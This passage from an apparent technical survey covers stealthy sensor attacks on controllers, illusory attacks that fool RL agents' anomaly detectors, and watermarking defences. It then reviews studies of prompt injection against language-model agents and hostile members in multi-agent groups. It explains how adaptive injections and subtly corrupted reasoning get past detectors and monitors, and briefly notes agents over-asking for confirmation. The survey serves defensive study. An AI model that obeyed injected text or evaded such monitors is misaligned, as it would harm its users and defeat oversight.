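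When ε is zero, δ is 1, so a strictly stealthy attacker can't do any damage in the model of Bai and colleagues. That attacker replaces the commands but leaves the sensors alone, so the readings still describe the real process, and if they look normal, the controller's estimates are as good as usual. In the tank example, a strictly stealthy attacker made the temperature four times as variable because the readings were no longer connected to the process, so normal readings weren't evidence that the temperature was normal.

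The definition of ε-stealthy is also fairly weak. If the divergence per reading stays at any fixed value above zero, the total keeps growing, and the controller will detect the attack given enough time. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) and *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) therefore use a stricter definition, which requires that no check has a detection rate more than ε above its false alarm rate, however long the controller waits.

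### Illusory attacks

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect rewards, and the resulting policy can depend on its sensors as much as any other controller does. Early attacks on such agents could change each observation only slightly, a rule borrowed from attacks on image classifiers. The rule doesn't require each observation to follow plausibly from the last, so an attacked agent might see a pole jump in a way that physics doesn't allow, which a monitoring system can detect.

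In work that first appeared in 2022, Franzmeyer and colleagues instead limited the divergence of the whole sequence. They call such an attack ε-illusory, where ε is the limit for a whole episode, whereas in the table above it is the limit for each reading. A perfect illusory attack has zero divergence.

A one-step task illustrates how a victim could detect false reports. The world is in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3. The victim sees a report of the state and chooses between two actions, one of which is right in A and the other in B. An attacker who always reports the wrong state makes the victim fail every time, but also makes A appear in two thirds of the reports instead of one third. A victim who kept count of the reports would notice after a little over 20 rounds, with error rates of about 5%.

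The perfect illusory attack always reports A as B, and reports B as A half the time. The table shows how often each combination occurs.

| True state | Reported as A | Reported as B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The totals match the true frequencies, so the reports contain no evidence of an attack. The victim is right only when the state and the report are both B, which happens a third of the time.

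The victim's average reward is 1 without an attack, 0 when every report is wrong and 1/6 under the perfect illusory attack. The last figure is 1/6 instead of 1/3 because the attacker lets the victim answer correctly only in state B, where a right answer earns less than in state A. If wrong answers earn nothing, these averages imply that a right answer earns 2 in state A and ½ in state B.

An attacker of this kind can avoid detection only if the state varies randomly. If A and B were equally likely, the attacker could reverse every report without changing the frequencies. If A had a probability of only 10%, it could misreport at most 20% of the time, because it would have to match each false report of A with a false report of B, which is possible only when the state is A. If the state were always B, a single report of A would reveal the attack.

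The victim must also be unable to see its rewards, or it would detect the drop from 1 to 1/6. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim gets no separate reward signal after deployment and must judge its success from its observations. This is realistic for a robot that finds out only at the end whether a job succeeded, but less so for a trading program that can check its bank balance.

In longer tasks, the perfect attack resembles the imaginary tank. The attacker first shows the victim a mirror image of the true starting state, so a pole that leans left appears to lean right. It then simulates how that false state would change in response to the victim's actions, and shows the victim the results. If left and right starts are equally common, the victim sees nothing unusual.

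The attacker must know the true state, everything the victim has seen and done, and the rules by which the environment changes. To train an ε-illusory attack, it can also test attacks against the victim's actual policy, which stays fixed throughout. The attacker doesn't know how many observations the victim will collect before deciding whether it is under attack.

### What the experiments showed

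Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks in four simulated environments. In CartPole the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and in Pendulum it applies a turning force to hold a pendulum upright. In Hopper and HalfCheetah it must move a simulated body to the right. They ran 200 episodes for each of five random seeds. The victim had a detector that had learned what normal episodes look like. The detector's threshold gave a false alarm in about 3% of normal episodes.

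The comparison was with SA-MDP attacks, in which an adversary uses reinforcement learning to find out how to change each observation within a budget. The table shows the victim's average reward and, in brackets, the share of episodes the detector flagged. The SA-MDP and ε-illusory attacks had a budget of 0.2, on a scale set by the largest observation, and the perfect attack had a budget of 1.

| Environment | No attack | SA-MDP | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
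|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector caught nearly all the SA-MDP attacks and hardly any of the illusory ones. At a smaller budget of 0.05, it still caught 76% to 100% of the SA-MDP attacks. Two standard methods for making the victim's policy more robust helped little at the larger budget, improving its performance by 15% and 8% on average.

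The perfect attack did much less harm in Hopper than elsewhere, and the victim kept about 70% of its normal reward. Requiring an attack to be completely undetectable can therefore limit the damage it does. The ε-illusory attack did far more damage in Hopper, but it was not guaranteed to be undetectable.

The low detection rates for ε-illusory attacks are weaker evidence than they look. In each environment, Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted ε to the sensitivity of the detector they then tested against. They also estimated the divergence only roughly, as the distance between each false observation and the one that the environment's rules predict. The results show that these attacks get past this detector, but a different one might catch more of them.

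In HalfCheetah, the detector flags about 30 of every 1,000 normal episodes, but it flagged none of the 1,000 episodes under the ε-illusory attack. A verifier who compared many episodes and treated too few alarms as suspicious could have noticed the attack. The perfect attack passes this check as well, because the detector flagged it at about the normal rate.

As part of the experiments, ten university students watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole and marked those that seemed to show a different system from the one in an introductory video. They marked 34% of the normal videos, 32% of those with an ε-illusory attack and 81% of those with the older SA-MDP attack. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between normal and illusory videos. The CartPole clips were also only ten frames long, and an operator who watched a system all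 day would have more evidence to judge by.

### Dynamic watermarking

All of these attacks work because the attacker can predict or observe everything the controller does. Satchidanandan and Kumar prevent this by adding a secret random number to each command. Their method, dynamic watermarking, extends Mo and Sinopoli's earlier defence against replay attacks to sensors that may report arbitrary false readings.

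In the tank, the actuator applies u[t] = g[t] + e[t], where g[t] is the policy's command and e[t] is an independent random draw with mean zero and variance σ_e². The variance can be public, but only the actuator has access to the draws. An honest sensor's readings include the draws' effect on the temperature, but an attacker who simulates a tank doesn't know which draws to include.

Let z[t] be the reported temperature. The actuator calculates how far each report is from what the policy's command alone would produce:

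r[t+1] = z[t+1] − a z[t] − b g[t]

If the sensor is honest, r[t+1] = b e[t] + w[t+1], the effect of the secret draw plus the natural noise. The actuator can then run two tests:

- **Total variance:** the average of r² should be b²σ_e² + σ_w².
- **Remaining variance:** after the actuator subtracts the known effect of its own draws, the average of (r − b e)² should be σ_w².

The next table shows why it needs both. It assumes that b, σ_e² and σ_w² are all 1.

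| What the sensor reports | Total variance (should be 2) | Remaining variance (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The true temperature | 2 | 1 |
| A tank with no disturbances at all | 0 | 1 |
| An imaginary tank with noise of variance 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Every disturbance with its sign reversed | 2 | 5 |

A sensor that reports no disturbances passes the remaining-variance test by coincidence, because subtracting the actuator's draws, e, from zero leaves a variance of 1. The other two false sensors have the right total variance but fail once the actuator subtracts its draws. A replay of old readings gives the same result as the imaginary tank because it contains old draws instead of the current ones.

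To prove that no false sensor can pass both tests while continuing to distort the readings, suppose the sensor's reports give r = b e + w + v, where v is the distortion. All averages are over an infinitely long run.

1. Passing the test of the remaining variance means that the average of (w + v)² is σ_w². The average of w² is already σ_w², so the average of v² plus twice the average of v·w must be zero.
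2. Passing the test of the total variance as well means that the average of e·(w + v) is zero. The draws are independent of the natural noise, so the average of e·v is also zero.
3. The attacker sees the real temperature, from which it can calculate the sum b e + w but not its two parts. Its best estimate of w is β(b e + w), where β = σ_w² / (b²σ_e² + σ_w²). Since v can depend only on what the attacker knows, the average of v·w equals β times the average of v·(b e + w).
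4. The average of e·v is zero by step 2, so the average of v·w equals β times itself. As β is less than 1, it must be zero. Step 1 then makes the average of v² zero.

An attacker who passes both tests forever therefore adds no distortion on average. If a is between −1 and 1, so that deviations in the tank die out without a controller, the average squared gap between the true and reported temperatures is also zero. The true temperature then varies exactly as much as the reported one.

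Satchidanandan and Kumar extend the result to systems with many sensors, all of which one attacker may control. Each actuator adds its own secret random values and checks that the reports respond to them. Together, the actuators must be able to push the system in every independent direction. Otherwise, the watermark may not reach some parts of the system, and an honest sensor there would have no watermark to report.

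### Why the random draws must be secret

Step 3 of the proof depends on e being secret. An attacker who knows e can subtract its effect from the real temperature change and recover w exactly, so β becomes 1 and step 4 fails. The attacker can then replace the real noise with made-up noise of the same variance and leave the watermark in place, so the false readings pass both tests.

The illusory attacker has this knowledge, because Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that it sees the victim's actions. If the victim adds random numbers to its actions, the attacker puts the altered actions into its simulation and the false observations respond just as they should. To be useful against this attacker, the draws would have to enter somewhere it can't see, for example inside a motor, after the command has left the agent. The motor, or a device that shares its secret, would also have to run the tests.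 (Checks on AI providers also use controlled randomness, but there the two sides share a seed.)

Watermarking can work only when later readings depend on earlier actions, so it would not help in the one-step example, where the victim receives the false report before it acts.

Stuxnet had taken over the computers that sent the commands, so draws generated on those computers would not have been secret from it. *On the detection of the presence of malicious components in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Dey and Chatterjee, 2023) studies the case in which all the sensors are honest but some actuators are not. The honest actuators add secret draws, and a check on the record of states looks for signs that other actuators are disobeying. The analysis excludes the case in which every actuator is malicious, because the attackers might then be able to hide forever.

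Das and colleagues establish conditions under which a check can detect the presence of a malicious actuator with no false alarms or misses. The check would need an infinitely long record, and it couldn't identify which actuator is malicious. They present the result as a first step and leave practical algorithms to later work.

### What a watermark does not rule out

The guarantee of zero distortion applies to an average over infinite time. An attacker who lies for an hour and is honest forever after also has an average distortion of zero, and an hour may be enough to wreck a centrifuge. Satchidanandan and Kumar therefore suggest running the tests over a moving window of recent readings. A short window detects short attacks but gives noisier averages, so the verifier has to accept more false alarms or use a stronger watermark.

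Wald's sequential test doesn't fit the problem of detecting a lying sensor. The verifier doesn't know how a lying sensor would behave, and it can never finally accept that a sensor is honest, because an attacker may wait months before starting. At any time, the verifier can only raise an alarm or keep watching.

In a simulation of a typical industrial process, an attacker began at step 4,500 to estimate the natural noise as well as it could and replace its estimate with fresh noise. The test statistic stayed within its normal range until the attack began and climbed steadily afterwards. The simulation shows that the method can work in a finite time, but no false alarm or miss rates were reported, and the watermark was as strong as the natural noise.

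Unstable systems are a more serious problem. Suppose the tank contains a chemical reaction that produces more heat as it gets hotter, so that a = 1.1. An attacker once reports a temperature that is 0.01 degrees too high. From then on, it reports the temperatures that would have followed if that reading had been true, including the effects of the secret draws, which it infers from the real temperature. The two tests detect nothing wrong after the first step. But the gap between the reported and real temperatures grows by 10% at each step, and after 97 steps it exceeds 100 degrees.

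Only the first false report contains any evidence of the attack, so the controller can't improve its chance of detecting it by waiting for more reports. That first report shifts the reading by 0.01 degrees, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, so even the best possible check has a detection rate only 0.4 percentage points above its false alarm rate. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* calls a system perfectly attackable if an attacker can push it arbitrarily far while meeting the stricter definition of stealth throughout. The unstable tank meets this definition even with a watermark.

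In a stable tank with a = 0.9, the same gap would shrink by 10% per step, which is why the guarantee about the real temperature applies only to stable systems. The watermark shows that the readings respond correctly to commands, but not that they started from the right level. To check the starting level, the controller needs another source of information, such as a second thermometer the attacker doesn't control.

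### The cost of a watermark

The watermark's random commands disturb the process they protect. In the stable tank, they raise the variance of the temperature from 1 to 1 + σ_e², so a watermark with a tenth of the variance of the natural noise makes the temperature variance 10% higher. Against an attacker who reports readings from an imaginary tank with the right total variance, the best test then needs at least 51 readings on average to keep both error rates to 5%. If the operator reduces the added variance to 1%, the test needs at least 527 readings, about ten times as many.

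The operator can't always reduce the added noise by accepting slower detection. If the natural noise isn't Gaussian, the proof by Satchidanandan and Kumar requires a watermark whose effect has the same distribution as that noise, which doubles the noise variance.

Recent work tries to use the watermark more efficiently. *DynaMark* (2025) reviews designs for linear systems that choose a fixed strength in advance, either to minimize disruption to the process or to maximize the KL divergence that an attack would cause. Other designs switch the watermark on at intervals, or only when the innovations meet some condition. An intermittent watermark disrupts the process less, but an attacker who could predict the gaps would know when to send false readings. *DynaMark* itself uses reinforcement learning to adjust the watermark on industrial machine tools, whose behaviour changes over time and does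 not fit the linear model with Gaussian noise.

A watermark of random commands is harder to analyze in a nonlinear system because each command's effect depends on the system's state. For a linear system, an engineer can calculate exactly how much a replay attack changes the variance of the innovations. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) notes that an exact calculation is much more complex for a nonlinear system. It instead uses incremental gains, which bound how far two runs of a system can drift apart when their inputs differ by a given amount, to estimate how well the watermark reveals a replay and how much it degrades performance. The operator can add the watermark to an existing plant without redesigning the controller or the detector.

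Agents that choose among a limited set of actions have received less attention. Most of the watermarking research that Das and colleagues list is about linear systems. They mention one algorithm for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, with bounds on the average time between false alarms and the average delay before detection. This setting is closer to that of the agents that illusory attacks target, but this algorithm too deals with attackers who falsify sensor data and cannot observe the actuators.

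The tests can also identify an honest sender. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) uses them to match each car in a camera's view to its address on a wireless network. Several cars may move in much the same way, but only one should respond to the secret variations in a particular car's controls.

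## Language-model agents that read text an attacker may have written

The forged readings in the last section misled a controller about a tank's temperature, and text can also mislead an agent about what its owner wants. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to continue text, chooses actions such as opening web pages, sending emails or paying bills. It takes instructions as text from its user, and it also reads web pages, emails and documents that other people wrote. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text the agent reads to make the agent do what the attacker wants. The injection is direct if the attacker is the user, and indirect if the attacker only writes something the agent later reads on a user's behalf.

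### Words without a reliable author

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent cannot tell from the text alone whether an adversary wrote it. In POMDP terms, the text is the observation, and the author and the author's intentions are part of the hidden state.

Suppose an agent that pays bills receives an email in which a supplier announces a new bank account, and 1% of such emails are fraudulent. If the wording is 20 times as common in fraudulent emails as in genuine ones, the agent should raise its estimate of the probability of fraud to about 17%. But if the fraudster uses the same wording as a genuine supplier, the estimate should stay at 1%. The KL divergence between the two kinds of email is then zero, as in a perfect illusory attack, and the agent can't detect the fraud by reading the email more carefully. It needs other evidence, such as a call to a phone number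 it already had.

The software around the model can partly identify where text came from. It can separate the user's request from the contents of a web page, though a single page may have many authors. It is harder to get the model to act on the distinction. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's text. This works because database commands have a formal grammar, which natural language lacks. The paper cites measurements in which current models failed to separate instructions from data reliably, even when researchers tried better prompts or more training.

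The agent's response is also random. Mostafavi models it as a draw that depends on what the agent has seen, so an agent may ignore an injection on one visit to a page and follow it on the next. Unlike the coin toss in matching pennies, this randomness doesn't protect the agent, because nobody chose the probabilities with an opponent in mind, and an attacker who can try again gets another chance to succeed with each draw.

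### From one attempt to 64

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes a browser agent. Most of their injections come from real websites that a deployed agent read between September 2025 and September 2026.

They tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the files, messages and tools each task needs. The first attempt on each task used the original injection. If it failed, other language models revised the injection based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in total. This is called an adaptive attack.

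The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded. The third column shows the calculated success rate for 64 attempts without revision; the calculation is explained below.

| Agent | Original injection, one attempt | Formula for 64 attempts | Observed within 64 attempts | Observed, goals that change application state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05 | 73 | 30.66 | 7.90 |
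| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 27 | 65.23 | 28.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 31 | 78.81 | 59.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93 | 85 | 92.87 | 83.51 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00 | 93 | 93.55 | 82.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93 | 85 | 95.02 | 90.03 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59 | 31 | 95.41 | 91.41 |

The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and the adaptive attack succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%. Many of the attacks only had to change the agent's answer. Attacks that had to change an application's state, such as by altering a file or sending a message, succeeded less often, particularly against Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were included in other tests in the paper but not in this one.

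An attacker who makes many attempts will succeed more often even without learning anything. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For Sonnet 5, p is 2.05% and the formula predicts that attacks succeed on 73% of tasks within 64 attempts, but the observed rate was less than half that. For GPT-5.5, p is 0.49% and the formula predicts 27%, but the observed rate was 65%.

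The formula is accurate only if all tasks are equally easy to attack. If they differ, it overestimates how often repeating the same injection works, because further attempts on an easy task add nothing once one has succeeded. If the injection had a 4.1% chance of success on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, the average would still be 2.05%, but 64 attempts would succeed on only about 47% of tasks. In the extreme case, the injection always works on 2.05% of tasks and never on the others, so 64 attempts succeed on no more tasks than one attempt does.

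Differences between tasks can only lower the figure, so they can't explain why the attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded more often than the formula predicts. Chance can't easily explain it either. The 0.49% comes from five successes in 1,024 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1%. Even then the formula would give only about 52%, so the rest must come from adaptation. The same reasoning applies to Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.

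For Sonnet 5, repeating the original injection 64 times could produce a success rate anywhere from 2% to 73%, depending on how much the tasks differ. The observed 31% lies in that range, so it doesn't show how much adaptation contributed. A comparison run with those 64 repeats would show this.

With Flash-Lite, the attack had succeeded on 79% of tasks after eight attempts, while the formula gives 28%, which suggests that revising the injections helped. The two figures nearly agree at 64 attempts because both are close to 100% by then.

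Narisetty and colleagues report figures from Anthropic for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, working on programming tasks. An adaptive attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The reported rates climb much more slowly than that, although Narisetty and colleagues describe a failure rate of this kind as climbing toward certainty. The gap probably arose because some cases were much harder to attack than others.

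The attacker in *BrowseSafe++* also gets more feedback than most real attackers would. It learns what the agent answered and which parts of the goal it failed to achieve. Someone who plants text on a public website might never find out that an agent had read it. Ma and colleagues assume a less informed attacker, who can count successes but not failures. For example, an attacker who redirects payments can see the money arrive but can't tell how many agents refused to send it.

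### Defences that rely on judgement

Some defences use a separate detector, usually another model, to screen what the agent reads for malicious text. Others try to make the agent's model ignore such text by marking outside text as untrusted, repeating the user's request after it, or training the model to give priority to the user. All of these depend on a model correctly judging words that an attacker can rewrite.

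Chen and colleagues trained a small detector to screen pages before the Flash-Lite agent read them. When the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead of the page's contents.

| Percentage of tasks | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeds | 4.00 | 1.37 |
| Attack succeeds within 8 attempts | 78.91 | 60.35 |
| Attack succeeds within 64 attempts | 93.55 | 84.18 |
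| Agent completes the user's task on a clean page | 97.85 | 91.21 |

The detector mainly slowed the attacker down. It blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, but the attacker soon found versions that it missed. Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 were on pages the detector had passed.

The detector also flagged 6.93% of clean pages. Most pages are harmless, and if only one in 1,000 contained an injection, the detector would block about 73 clean pages for every attack it stopped. Chen and colleagues also tested a stricter threshold for flagging a page. It cut the false alarm rate on one text version of the pages from 7.40% to 0.88%, but their figures imply that the miss rate rose from about 6% to about 16%.

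A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues showed this by giving 15 models the same attacked pages in two separate tests. In one, the model had to say whether the page contained an injection, and in the other it had to carry out a user's task. Models followed the injection in 11,035 cases, and in 74% of these the same model recognised the injection in the other test. The test made failure fairly easy, because the researchers counted even partial compliance as following and the agents had instructions to finish the task without asking for confirmation.

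Other tests of adaptive attacks give similar results. PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but Ma and colleagues raised the success rate to 28.0% by automatically revising the injections. Narisetty and colleagues cite work by Milad Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks broke 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%. Ma and colleagues note that those attacks often needed human help and assumed full knowledge of the defence, so 90% is closer to a worst case than to a typical rate.

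Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, report that adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against defences for agents that look at screenshots of web pages. This average is a poor measure of how much adapting helps an attacker, because fixed attacks already succeeded about 90% of the time without a defence and most of the defences barely reduced that. One detector, SnapGuard, reduced the success rate of fixed attacks to 15.9% for one kind of agent and 24.3% for another, but adaptive attacks raised these rates to 80.6% and 78.3%.

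Zhang and colleagues then retrained a different detector on their own attack pages, and the attacks' success rate fell to 0%. But the detector's false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one kind of agent and 76.7% for the other. The 0% applies only to the original attack pages, and an attacker who adapts to the new detector might do better. All of these tests used a fairly small model as the agent.

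### Rules enforced outside the model

The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes follow an injection and to limit what it can do. Ordinary program code serves as a reference monitor, the computer security term for a check that every action must pass before it takes effect. The attacker must be unable to alter this check, and it must be simple enough for people to verify.

Suppose code enforces a rule that an agent may pay only accounts on a fixed list, up to $500 a day in total. Nothing the agent reads can make it pay $10,000 to a stranger, because the code compares the account number and amount with fixed values, and rewording an email doesn't change the comparison. A verifier can also check the rule as it would for a deterministic agent, since a single payment to an unlisted account proves that something is wrong.

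Progent, one such system, checks the name and contents of each tool call, which is a request an agent makes to act on other software. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks, with a small open model as the agent, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Success rate of attacks (%) | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
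|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Workplace chat | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Email and calendar | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

Progent reduced the success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. An adaptive attacker can reuse the standard attack, so they should be able to do at least as well with it. The lower figure therefore reflects this particular attack more than it reflects Progent. Narisetty and colleagues designed the adaptive attack by hand to influence the language model that writes Progent's rules, and they suspect that it also made the agent less likely to obey. In banking, the success rate rose from 1.9% to 3.7%. They attribute this to noise, although the rise is larger than the standard deviation of either figure.

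Another reason for caution is that the agent was weak and never followed an injection in the email and calendar tasks, so those tasks did not test the defence. Narisetty and colleagues also work for a company that builds security tools of this type, and they describe the results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. They did not try attacks that use only permitted actions, or attacks optimised with access to the model's internals. Ma and colleagues provide some independent support. Five defences stopped nearly all fixed attacks on their agent, which ran GPT-4o-mini, but their adaptive attack got past all of them except Progent.

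Rules can also be applied to what a model writes. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a model three secrets and let an adaptive attacker, posing as a user, try to extract them. Defences that relied on the model's own judgement held for between 49 and 277 rounds of ten attacks each before most or all of the secrets came out. An output filter, which compares each reply with the hidden text and blocks any match, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.)

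This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers checked replies for leaks with the same kind of exact matching that the filter used. The test would have missed any secret that got past the filter in reworded or encoded form, so it could hardly have found a failure. Even with a perfect test, zero observed failures would not prove that the failure rate was zero. The test also used direct injection by a hostile user, so it provides little evidence about agents that read an attacker's text while working for an honest user. Like Narisetty and colleagues, some of the researchers work for a company that sells products in this area.

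Moving a check outside the model isn't enough to stop attacks. Deep and colleagues also tested a defence that screened incoming messages for known attack patterns, partly with fixed code. It failed after 39 rounds, sooner than any of the defences that relied on the model's judgement. A list of permitted accounts can be complete, but a list of forbidden phrases can't, because an attacker can phrase a request in endless ways.

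### What the rules leave open

Restricting payments to a list of permitted accounts doesn't ensure that each payment is right, because an attacker could still get the agent to pay a genuine supplier for a fake invoice. Rules about actions also don't stop an injection that only makes the agent write a misleading summary. In *BrowseSafe++*, changing the agent's answer was the easier kind of attack.

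Stricter rules limit what an agent may do based on where its information came from. Under one version of the Biba model, which dates from the 1970s, a program that has read untrusted data may no longer authorise important actions. An agent that had read a stranger's email could still summarise it but could not send money. This blocks many attacks, but it depends on labelling the origin of data correctly. If a user pastes an attacker's text into a request, the system will treat it as the user's own words. Information can also leak indirectly, for example when an attacker learns something from whether an error occurs. CaMeL, a system that tracks the origin of each piece of data, has this weakness, as its developers showed.

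Such rules are hardest to apply when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads. Ma and colleagues divide tasks by how much the user specifies. In some tasks, the user gives the action and all its details, such as paying a named person $50. In others, the user gives only the action and leaves the details to a document, such as paying the attached bill. In the rest, the user asks the agent to do whatever an email says. Attacks succeeded much more often on this last kind, where the user hasn't specified an action that a rule could compare with the agent's.

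The agent can ask the user to approve each doubtful action, but people who see many such requests stop reading them carefully. *AgentDyn* (2026), which tests ten defences on open-ended tasks, reports that agents often stopped to ask for confirmation and completed significantly fewer tasks as a result. Ignoring all outside instructions would be safer but would make the agent less useful, since most instructions from third parties are benign and helpful, as *AgentDrift* (2026) notes in discussing those tests. For example, an agent has to follow the instructions on a government form to fill it in.

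The loss of usefulness varies by system. In the test by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. CaMeL, tested with a stronger model, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% without a defence, and used a little under three times as much text. Because the two tests used different models, they don't show that CaMeL generally loses less usefulness or needs less computation. An attack success rate means little without the task completion rate, because an agent that does nothing also has an attack success rate of zero.

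### Whether a low failure rate is enough

Developers do not expect models to become immune to prompt injection. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, ranks prompt injection as the most serious vulnerability in applications built on language models. People disagree about how much protection an agent needs before it goes into use.

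One view is that a low failure rate with several layers of defence is acceptable. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.5 fit this view, since Anthropic reports security as a rate that a developer can measure and reduce. The results for original injections also support it. Most of these injections came from real websites, and at least 96% of them failed against every agent. If an agent met 1,000 such pages a year, followed the injections on 0.5% of them and lost an average of $100 each time, the yearly loss would be $500, which a user might well accept for a useful agent.

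Layers can reduce the damage too. When Deep and colleagues combined all their defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks still leaked something. But the worst leak scored 0.1 on their scale from 0 to 1, while the worst leak under each single defence that relied on the model scored at least 0.9. Other layers slow attacks down, which gives the operator time to notice them.

The opposing view is that security needs limits that software can enforce. Narisetty and colleagues argue that a low failure rate reduces the number of incidents but puts no bound on them. Deep and colleagues conclude that only trusted staff should have access to systems that handle sensitive operations until fixed safeguards are in place and have passed adaptive tests. Narisetty and colleagues also cite a warning in OWASP's guidance that a model that screens for injections is open to injection itself.

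An attacker's chance of success depends largely on how many attempts they get. A website owner who can try only once faces odds like those for the original injections, while someone who can practise faces odds closer to those for adapted ones. Blocking an attacker after a few failures may not be enough, because they can practise on a private copy of one agent before approaching another. When Zhang and colleagues took pages they had optimised against one agent and tried them unchanged on two others, the attacks succeeded in 84% to 95% of runs.

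An operator may also get little warning of a successful attack. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks on the Flash-Lite agent with the detector changed the state of an application in 194 cases, and in 182 of those the agent also completed the user's task. A user who judged the agent only by whether it completed the task would have missed most of these attacks. The victim of an illusory attack who can't see its reward is in a similar position.

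The best assurance a developer can offer depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If the agent only summarises documents, the developer can offer at most a measured failure rate, because no simple rule can detect a misleading summary. Payments can be limited by a rule, such as a cap of $500 a day. The cap holds losses to that amount even if an attack works 95% of the time, whereas an attack that works only 0.5% of the time can empty an account that has no cap.

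## Groups of language-model agents with a hostile member

Developers sometimes have several language-model agents answer the same question, discuss it and settle on a joint answer, hoping they will catch each other's mistakes. Each agent reads text from the others, and an attacker can write part of that text by controlling one agent or injecting instructions into something it reads.

Computer scientists have studied the general problem since 1980 under the name Byzantine agreement. A Byzantine agent is a group member that may behave arbitrarily, including by telling different members different lies. The honest members must all settle on the same value, and if they all start with the same value, they must settle on that one.

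Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport showed that a group of N members, B of them hostile, can guarantee agreement among its honest members only if N ≥ 3B + 1. Their result assumes that every member can message every other, that messages arrive on time and that the receiver knows who sent each one. The group needs more than an honest majority (2B + 1 members) because a hostile member can tell different members different things.

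Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl form a group and one of them is hostile. Bob tells Ann "yes", but Carl reports that Bob told him "no". Ann can't tell whether Bob told them different things or Carl is lying. Adding a fourth member, Dana, solves the problem. If Carl is the liar, Dana's report confirms what Bob told Ann. If Bob is the liar, the other three honestly share what he told them and can all adopt the majority answer.

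Larger systems often require 2B + 1 members to sign a decision, where B is the maximum number of hostile members. In a group of 3B + 1, any two sets of 2B + 1 signers share at least B + 1 members. At least one of these is honest and won't sign two conflicting decisions.

### When honest members give different answers

The members of a classical system are usually replicas, which run the same deterministic program on the same inputs. Honest replicas produce identical outputs, so any difference proves that at least one replica is faulty or hostile. If at most B replicas can be faulty or hostile, an output produced by B + 1 of them must be correct, and any replica that produced a different output must be faulty or hostile.

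Language-model agents choose their words partly at random, so honest agents may give the same answer in different words, or different answers. Agents that run the same model can avoid this by sharing a seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this variation can conceal an attack. The agents in the study gave a verdict on a claim and explained their reasoning. A small model converted each response into a direction in space, with similar directions for texts with similar meanings.

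Half of the honest responses were more than about 30 degrees from the centre of the group, and a tenth were more than 57 degrees away. Attacks that kept the verdict but corrupted the reasoning had median distances of 33 to 49 degrees. A cutoff that keeps 90% of honest responses would therefore let through more than half of these attacks.

Comparing the wording directly caught 38% to 80% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 5%, while the check based on meaning caught 0% to 8%. A stricter output format also made attacks easier to detect, because it reduced the spread of honest responses about twentyfold without bringing the attacks any closer to the centre.

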